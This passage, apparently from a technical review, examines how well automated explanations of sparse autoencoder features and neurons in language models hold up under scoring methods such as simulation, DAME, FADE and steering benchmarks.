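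The Arabic-script feature shows how large the difference can be. Arabic script makes up only 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active, but 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Overall, 81% of active tokens are Arabic script, so about one in five is something else. If the feature were always a quarter as strong on those other tokens as on Arabic, an explanation that mentioned only Arabic script could still score 0.99.

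Such mismatches don't always show that a feature has a second meaning. Anthropic compared its DNA feature with a simple check for strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and the two often disagreed where the feature was weakly active. In all but two of the sampled disagreements, the text was DNA that the check missed because it was too strict, for example a sequence with a space in it.

Anthropic also raises the possibility that a feature points in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose a feature is tilted 20 degrees from the direction for its main meaning towards a perpendicular direction for an unrelated meaning. Without a threshold, its activation would be 0.94 of full strength on the main meaning and 0.34 on the other. If the two meanings were equally common and equally strong in the network, an explanation of the main meaning alone could score 0.94.

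How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Strong activations have larger effects on the model's output, so Anthropic considers it most important to interpret those correctly. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. But someone who treats any activation of the feature, however weak, as a sign of Arabic will be wrong about one time in five.

Judging a unit by the examples that activate it most strongly can be misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an older language model, whose neurons could seem to encode one simple concept when they encoded something more complex. Anthropic sampled examples from the whole activation range to avoid a similar mistake.

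Cunningham and colleagues give one example of a feature that passes this check better than its counterpart in the default basis. Their apostrophe feature still responds to similar punctuation when it activates weakly, whereas the residual-stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different activation levels. But they plotted how often each token occurs at each level, which works only for features that respond to a small set of tokens, so the example can't represent features that depend on context.

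### Dominance and the DAME score

An average score also gives every feature the same weight, however much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Zhang and Wang measure that share as *dominance*. On input $x$, the dominance of feature $i$ is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. If three features are active on a token, with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is the average over all inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the activation on an average input, although the dictionaries have thousands of entries.

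Zhang and Wang then score features with a method they call Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME):

1. Rank the features by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups and sample 20 from each.
2. Have a language model, Mistral 7B, write a one-sentence explanation of each feature from the 20 sequences that activate it most.
3. Sort other sequences into groups of high, middle and low activation. The low group may include sequences on which the feature is silent.
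4. Give the same model the explanation and one sequence from each group, and ask it to rank the three by activation.
5. Repeat this for 20 questions. The score is the share of questions with the whole order correct, which random guessing would achieve one time in six.

Detection tests only whether a passage activates the feature, so it can't distinguish two explanations that differ only in how strong they say the activation is. Zhang and Wang tested this on 80 artificial features. Each had a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the high and middle activation levels. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts strength on a numerical scale, as OpenAI's does, did so for 67, and methods similar to detection and fuzzing did so for at most 22.

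They applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. On average, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The difference varied between collections of SAEs:

| Model (SAE collection) | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (SAEBench) | 61.3% | 67.6% | −6.3 |
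| Gemma 2 2B (CanRager) | 63.1% | 67.8% | −4.7 |
| TinyStories, one layer (newly trained) | 64.9% | 68.0% | −3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B (SAEBench) | 60.7% | 63.5% | −2.8 |
| GPT-2 Small (JBloom) | 66.5% | 67.9% | −1.4 |
| OPT-125M (newly trained) | 44.0% | 43.4% | +0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (newly trained) | 65.3% | 62.6% | +2.7 |

So the effect is common but small, and it reverses in two collections. Its size depends heavily on the models that write and apply the explanations. On six SAEs, replacing Mistral with GPT-5.6 Sol in one or both roles changed the average difference from −11.3 points to between −3.3 and −18.8.

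Detection-style scoring can miss the difference completely. Zhang and Wang chose two SAEs in which the dominant features scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower on DAME. When they tested the same features with yes-or-no questions, the dominant ones scored 0.1 and 0.4 points higher.

Dominant features still scored lower than other features when explanations were longer. On 28 SAEs, Zhang and Wang raised the requested limit from 15 words to 30 and then 60. The explanations grew from 23 words to 35 on average, and scores rose slightly for all features, but the difference stayed between 4 and 5 points. If the dominant features just had a few extra meanings that wouldn't fit in a short sentence, the longer limits should have narrowed the difference.

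### Does a low DAME score mean several meanings?

Zhang and Wang describe DAME as evidence relevant to monosemanticity but not proof of it, because the test doesn't count the concepts a feature represents. Suppose the Socrates and Los Angeles feature activates equally on every mention of either, apart from tiny random variation, and the low group contains only passages where it doesn't activate. If the explanation names both meanings, the judge can pick out the passage with no activation but has to guess the order of the other two, so the score is 50%. A feature with one meaning and a perfect explanation also scores 50%. If the explanation of the two-meaning feature names only Socrates, the score falls to about 29%.

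DAME therefore penalises an incomplete explanation, as simulation does, but it penalises unpredictable activation strength just as readily. Among the dominant features that Zhang and Wang show, one with an explanation about XML tags and their attributes scored 0, while another with an explanation covering conjunctions, prepositions and modal verbs scored 0.9. Judging by the explanations, the XML feature is at least as likely to have a single meaning.

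The test also leaves out rare features, because a feature must be active in at least 80 of the scanned sequences to qualify. A typical scan covers 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. A feature active on 0.01% of tokens would be active fewer than three times in that sample, so DAME would never test the Socrates and Los Angeles feature. Most features in Anthropic's one-layer model would not qualify either, because they are typically active on no more than one token in a thousand. The results therefore cover only fairly common features, even in the least dominant quarter.

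Artificial data gives more direct evidence about the number of meanings, because the concepts are known. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on activations built from 128 concepts. For each feature, they found the single concept and the "either of two concepts" combination that matched it best, then measured both correlations on new data:

| Features | Best single concept | Best "either of two" |
|---|---|---|
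| Most dominant quarter | 0.447 | 0.616 |
| Other three quarters | 0.273 | 0.363 |

According to the ceiling formula, if a feature has at least two equal, rare meanings, naming two instead of one should multiply the correlation by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The ratios here are 1.38 and 1.33. The concepts may not be rare or equal enough for the formula to hold exactly, but the ratios suggest that many of these features respond to more than one concept, whether or not those concepts are dominant.

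In the same table, dominant features correlate more strongly with their best-matching single concept than other features do, which complicates the claim about dominance. Zhang and Wang object that this correlation is a poor measure of monosemanticity. A feature that responds to only part of a concept can correlate weakly with the whole concept even if the feature is never active outside that concept.

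They prefer to measure how reliably one concept is present when the feature is active, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than chance. Dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on the dictionary's size, and the rest between 0.10 and 0.11. The difference is statistically clear across 210 SAEs, but it is tiny compared with the distance between either group and 1. SAEs may do better on real networks than on this artificial data, but the result is a reason not to assume that sparse training produces single-meaning features.

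### When a good explanation misses part of a feature's role

Zhang and Wang also claim that dominant features are more redundant. They call two features redundant if their decoder directions, which determine what each feature contributes to the reconstruction, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Still, in one count by SAE design, fewer than 4% of dominant features had a redundant partner.

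Redundancy between features doesn't lower their simulation scores, because each feature is explained and tested separately. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times, so a different explanation could describe each one well. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active, both raised the logit of the same test word by similar amounts.

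They call this pattern *feature sharding*, in which one direction is divided among features that are active in different contexts. The explanations "the word 'the'" and "possessives" make the two features sound more different than they are.

*Feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues describe in *A is for Absorption*, causes a different problem. A general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature also represents the general property there. For example, suppose an SAE has one feature for words beginning with P and another for "Paris". Every "Paris" begins with P, so the Paris feature can also represent the first letter, which lets the SAE use one fewer active feature. The letter feature then doesn't activate on "Paris", although its explanation is still "words beginning with P".

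The scores would hardly change. If "Paris" makes up 5% of the words beginning with P, the letter feature's explanation has a precision of 0.95 and full recall, so it scores about 0.97. The Paris feature can score 1 with the explanation "Paris", even though it now represents both the city and the first letter. It has a single meaning only if meanings are counted by the text that activates it rather than by what it contributes. Some dense SAE features raise a similar difficulty.

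Leask and colleagues studied compound features more generally in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025). They asked whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (made up of indivisible features). According to Zhang and Wang's summary, they found evidence against all three. One of their methods was to train a second sparse autoencoder, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first.

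A feature that a meta-SAE can divide isn't necessarily polysemantic. Suppose the direction of a tax law feature is the sum of a direction for taxes and a direction for law, and the feature activates only when the text involves both. Then "tax law" is a single meaning and a good explanation. The direction of the Socrates and Los Angeles feature might also divide in two, but either topic alone is enough to activate that feature. The decomposition could look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether each activating text involves both topics or only one.

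A one-sentence explanation of a compound feature may correctly describe when the feature is active, and even predict its activations perfectly, without showing that the feature has parts or that other features share those parts.

### Hidden meanings in features and neurons

The dominance results compare SAE features with each other, not with neurons, so they don't show whether features have fewer hidden meanings than neurons with the same score.

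Anthropic's blinded ratings come closer, because they covered features and neurons across the whole activation range. But the typical neuron got no interpretation, so it had no apparent single meaning that could obscure others. The ratings compare how interpretable the units are overall, not how often a unit that seems to have one meaning turns out to have several.

Features also appear less polysemantic than neurons on PRISM's polysemanticity score, but the score uses only the top 1% of a unit's activations, so it leaves out the weaker ones, where Anthropic expects hidden meanings. The specificity ratings in Claude 3 Sonnet include weaker activations, and features were rated more specific than neurons there too, though the two came from different parts of the model.

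A more direct test would match features and neurons from the same layer by simulation score. Annotators who didn't know which were which would read passages that weakly activate each unit and sort the ones that don't fit its explanation into near misses and unrelated meanings. If a neuron and a feature both score 0.8 but the neuron is weakly active on more unrelated topics, the feature would have an advantage that the score doesn't measure. If they are equally mixed, much of the apparent difference in how many meanings neurons and features have would come from how few neurons reach 0.8.

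## Whether higher scores go with causal effects and practical use

If an explanation captures what a unit represents, it should also help predict what happens when someone changes the unit. Simulation scores don't test this, because the simulator predicts only activations. Anthropic's output-token test did, and features did better than neurons. But that test used a one-layer model, where researchers can calculate a unit's effect from the weights. In deeper models they have to intervene by changing the unit's value while the model runs and seeing how the output differs.

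### OpenAI's most confident explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. For the test on text, they sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron responded. To find activity that the explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation.

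The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", did not activate on "Thursday" in one test sentence but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. If these rates held on ordinary text, the correlation for a unit that is either on or off, and rarely on, would be about 0.57, well below the 0.8 that these explanations had scored.

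The original scores could be so much higher because they came from only ten excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts will reveal the error about 0.5% of the time.

Their test is biased because it counts any activation above zero, however faint. This lowers recall, because weak background activity counts as something the explanation missed, and raises precision, because a prediction counts as correct even when the neuron is barely active. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between the original scores and the F1 scores, but every neuron in the sample had an original score between 0.8 and 1. A correlation within such a narrow range is weak evidence about the score in general.

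The intervention test used tasks that depend on a particular concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, replacing their values with those from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and recalling capital cities. For each task, the team ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, then replaced the values of the top 1%, 6% and so on up to the whole layer.

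On most tasks, neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Explanations about numbers did better than random, but far worse than a simple baseline that picked the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons ranked highest by that baseline accounted for 80% of the effect.

So the layer's neurons do affect the output, and their activity patterns help locate the ones that matter, which means much of the failure must lie in the explanations. But 20% of a GPT-2 XL layer is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. Changing one neuron might have little visible effect for even a perfect description to predict.

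### What later explainers changed

These are results about explanations from 2023, which GPT-4 wrote from a handful of top excerpts. Later explainers see more examples, and some choose among many candidate descriptions. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, evaluated newer descriptions with four measures:

- *Clarity* is high if new text written from the description activates the unit more than ordinary text does.
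- *Responsiveness* is high if existing passages that contain the described concept activate the unit more than other passages do.
- *Purity* is high if the unit's strongest activations fall only on passages that contain the concept.
- *Faithfulness* is the largest increase in concept-related output that the evaluators can produce by changing the unit's activation.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have much higher simulation scores than OpenAI's descriptions. Many of the high-scoring descriptions had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the average, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the explainer's training on descriptions with high simulation scores. Their own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity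 but much higher responsiveness and purity.

Better explainers have improved explanations' fit to input text more than their fit to causal effects. When Puri and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as explainer, clarity rose from 0.50 to 0.61 and purity from 0.66 to 0.73, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. Adding more worked examples to the explainer's prompt also raised the study's three other measures without a clear trend in faithfulness.

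The measures also help show whether a bad match comes from the description or the unit. One SAE feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is only "belt". Because this description is imprecise, text written from it rarely activates the feature, so clarity is low, although responsiveness and purity are high. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so no short description built around "each" would have high purity.

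A description that is too narrow can lower purity, just as it can lower a simulation score, even if the unit has a single meaning. High purity doesn't guarantee a single meaning, because Puri and colleagues allow a unit to encode unrelated topics as long as its description names them all.

### Describing effects instead of inputs

An explainer given only activating text may be unlikely to describe what a unit does. Paulo and colleagues therefore wrote a second kind of explanation from a feature's effects. They amplified the feature on ten prompts and gave the explainer the next tokens that became more likely. They scored the resulting explanation with *intervention scoring*, which measures how much more plausible the explanation becomes when a language model is given text written with the feature amplified.

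The score is the average log-probability that the scoring model gives to the explanation after reading the altered text, minus the average after reading normal text. If the model gives the explanation "reputation" a probability of 1% after normal text and 4% after altered text, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

This comparison is fair only if all the interventions are equally strong. A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and an explanation can then score well just by naming those words. Paulo and colleagues adjusted each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount. They measured the change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

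The "reputation" feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which has a detection score of only 0.6, shows why the second kind of explanation is useful. The feature is active where words about reputation are likely to come next, so describing its inputs would mean explaining how the model predicts those words.

In the same layer, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Many features with poor explanations of their inputs had good explanations of their effects. But the two tests used different explanations for each feature, so the correlation doesn't measure whether one explanation can predict both activity and effects. In early layers, intervention scores were low throughout and had little correlation with fuzzing scores. An SAE with random weights had no interpretable effects even in late layers, so the intervention score depends on having trained directions.

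Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated the two roles without using written explanations. For each feature in Gemma 2, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. A feature's *input score* is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. Its *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the model's probability of producing a token on the list.

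Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In early layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in late layers the reverse was true. One feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write coherently about hair.

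An input score of 0 means only that the feature is active on different tokens from the ones it promotes. The activating text may still be easy to describe, and the "hair" feature might have a simple trigger. These results are therefore good evidence that a feature's inputs and effects differ, but not that features with good explanations tend to have weak effects.

Newer methods increasingly test explanations against both the inputs that activate a unit and the unit's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining descriptions of inputs and outputs gave the best results on both kinds of test. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a judge reads an explanation and three sets of completions, then picks the set produced by amplifying the explained unit, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. *SAEScientist-Bench*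 (2026) scores how selectively a feature activates separately from how much it changes the model's output, and uses a random direction of the same size as a control.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

*Steering* means changing a model's internal activity to push its output towards a chosen concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five designs and six sparsity levels.

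The interpretability score was SAEBench's version of detection, averaged over 100 features per SAE. The steering score came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A judge gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero, so a text that only repeats a concept word such as "hair" scores zero.

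The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token and −0.05 with about 820. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs across the three models, so the exact values are uncertain. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied had close to 50 active features per token, and the overall correlation of 0.298 may understate the relationship for SAEs that sparse.

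Wang and colleagues then selected features for steering by amplifying each one on a neutral prompt, measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and keeping the features that changed it a lot. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. Selecting features by Arad and colleagues' output score also raised the average, but by less.

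After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.069, with an interval that includes zero. The paper concludes that interpretability is irrelevant to the most effective steering features, and perhaps harmful. But this second correlation uses a different outcome, each SAE's percentage improvement over its own earlier score, rather than how well the SAE steers after selection.

Percentage improvement can rank SAEs differently from steering scores. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30, a 200% improvement, and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, a 100% improvement. If the second SAE is also more interpretable, higher interpretability goes with better steering before and after selection, but with a smaller percentage improvement. The result therefore doesn't establish that the original correlation between interpretability and steering disappears. The interpretability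 score was also still an average over 100 features, not a score for the selected ones.

Feature selection matters in practice, but the size of the benefit depends on the baseline. Arad and colleagues report that filtering features by output score improves steering by a factor of two to three, which is roughly the gain over AxBench's published SAE results. The best filter improved scores over their own unfiltered features by a factor of 1.9 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 1.2 in another.

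### Neurons and features under the same test

A correlation among SAEs doesn't show whether neurons or features have effects that better match their explanations. Huang and colleagues tested only neurons, while Wang and colleagues tested only SAE features, as did Arad and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues scored neurons by fuzzing and detection but not by intervention.

*FADE* is the only one of these studies that steers with both individual neurons and SAE features and scores both against written descriptions. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with 1,000 features from an SAE at the same layer, using the same method to write the descriptions:

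| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The differences on the first three measures are modest, and neurons lead on clarity. Puri and colleagues suggest that features are more monosemantic but need more precise descriptions, as with the feature for "under someone's belt". Faithfulness shows by far the largest relative difference. Neurons scored between 0.009 and 0.025 in all four layers tested, so layer 20 is not unusual.

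However, the interventions on neurons and features weren't equally strong. The evaluators multiplied a neuron's current activation by factors from −50 to 50, but for features they multiplied the largest activation found in the dataset. Suppose a neuron and a feature both have a maximum activation of 5, and the neuron's current activation is 0.02. Multiplying by 50 then sets the neuron to 1 and the feature to 250. The evaluators also didn't check whether the steered text still made sense, so a feature could score well by making the model repeat a word. The features also come from the residual stream, while the neurons come from the MLP.

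Some of the difference is probably real, since Huang and colleagues also failed to change GPT-2 XL's behaviour through single neurons. But a weak effect isn't evidence that a neuron has several meanings, because it could respond to one concept and contribute to the right output alongside hundreds of other neurons, with too little influence to noticeably change the generated text.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) offers a fairer comparison of strength, though not for single neurons. It builds features from groups of MLP neurons and steers with them at seven fixed values of KL divergence, as Paulo and colleagues did with SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, these groups matched and often exceeded strong baselines, including SAE features. Neurons can therefore support effective steering without an SAE, but, as with DUNE's subunits, this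 first requires finding new units that fit the concepts better than individual neurons do.
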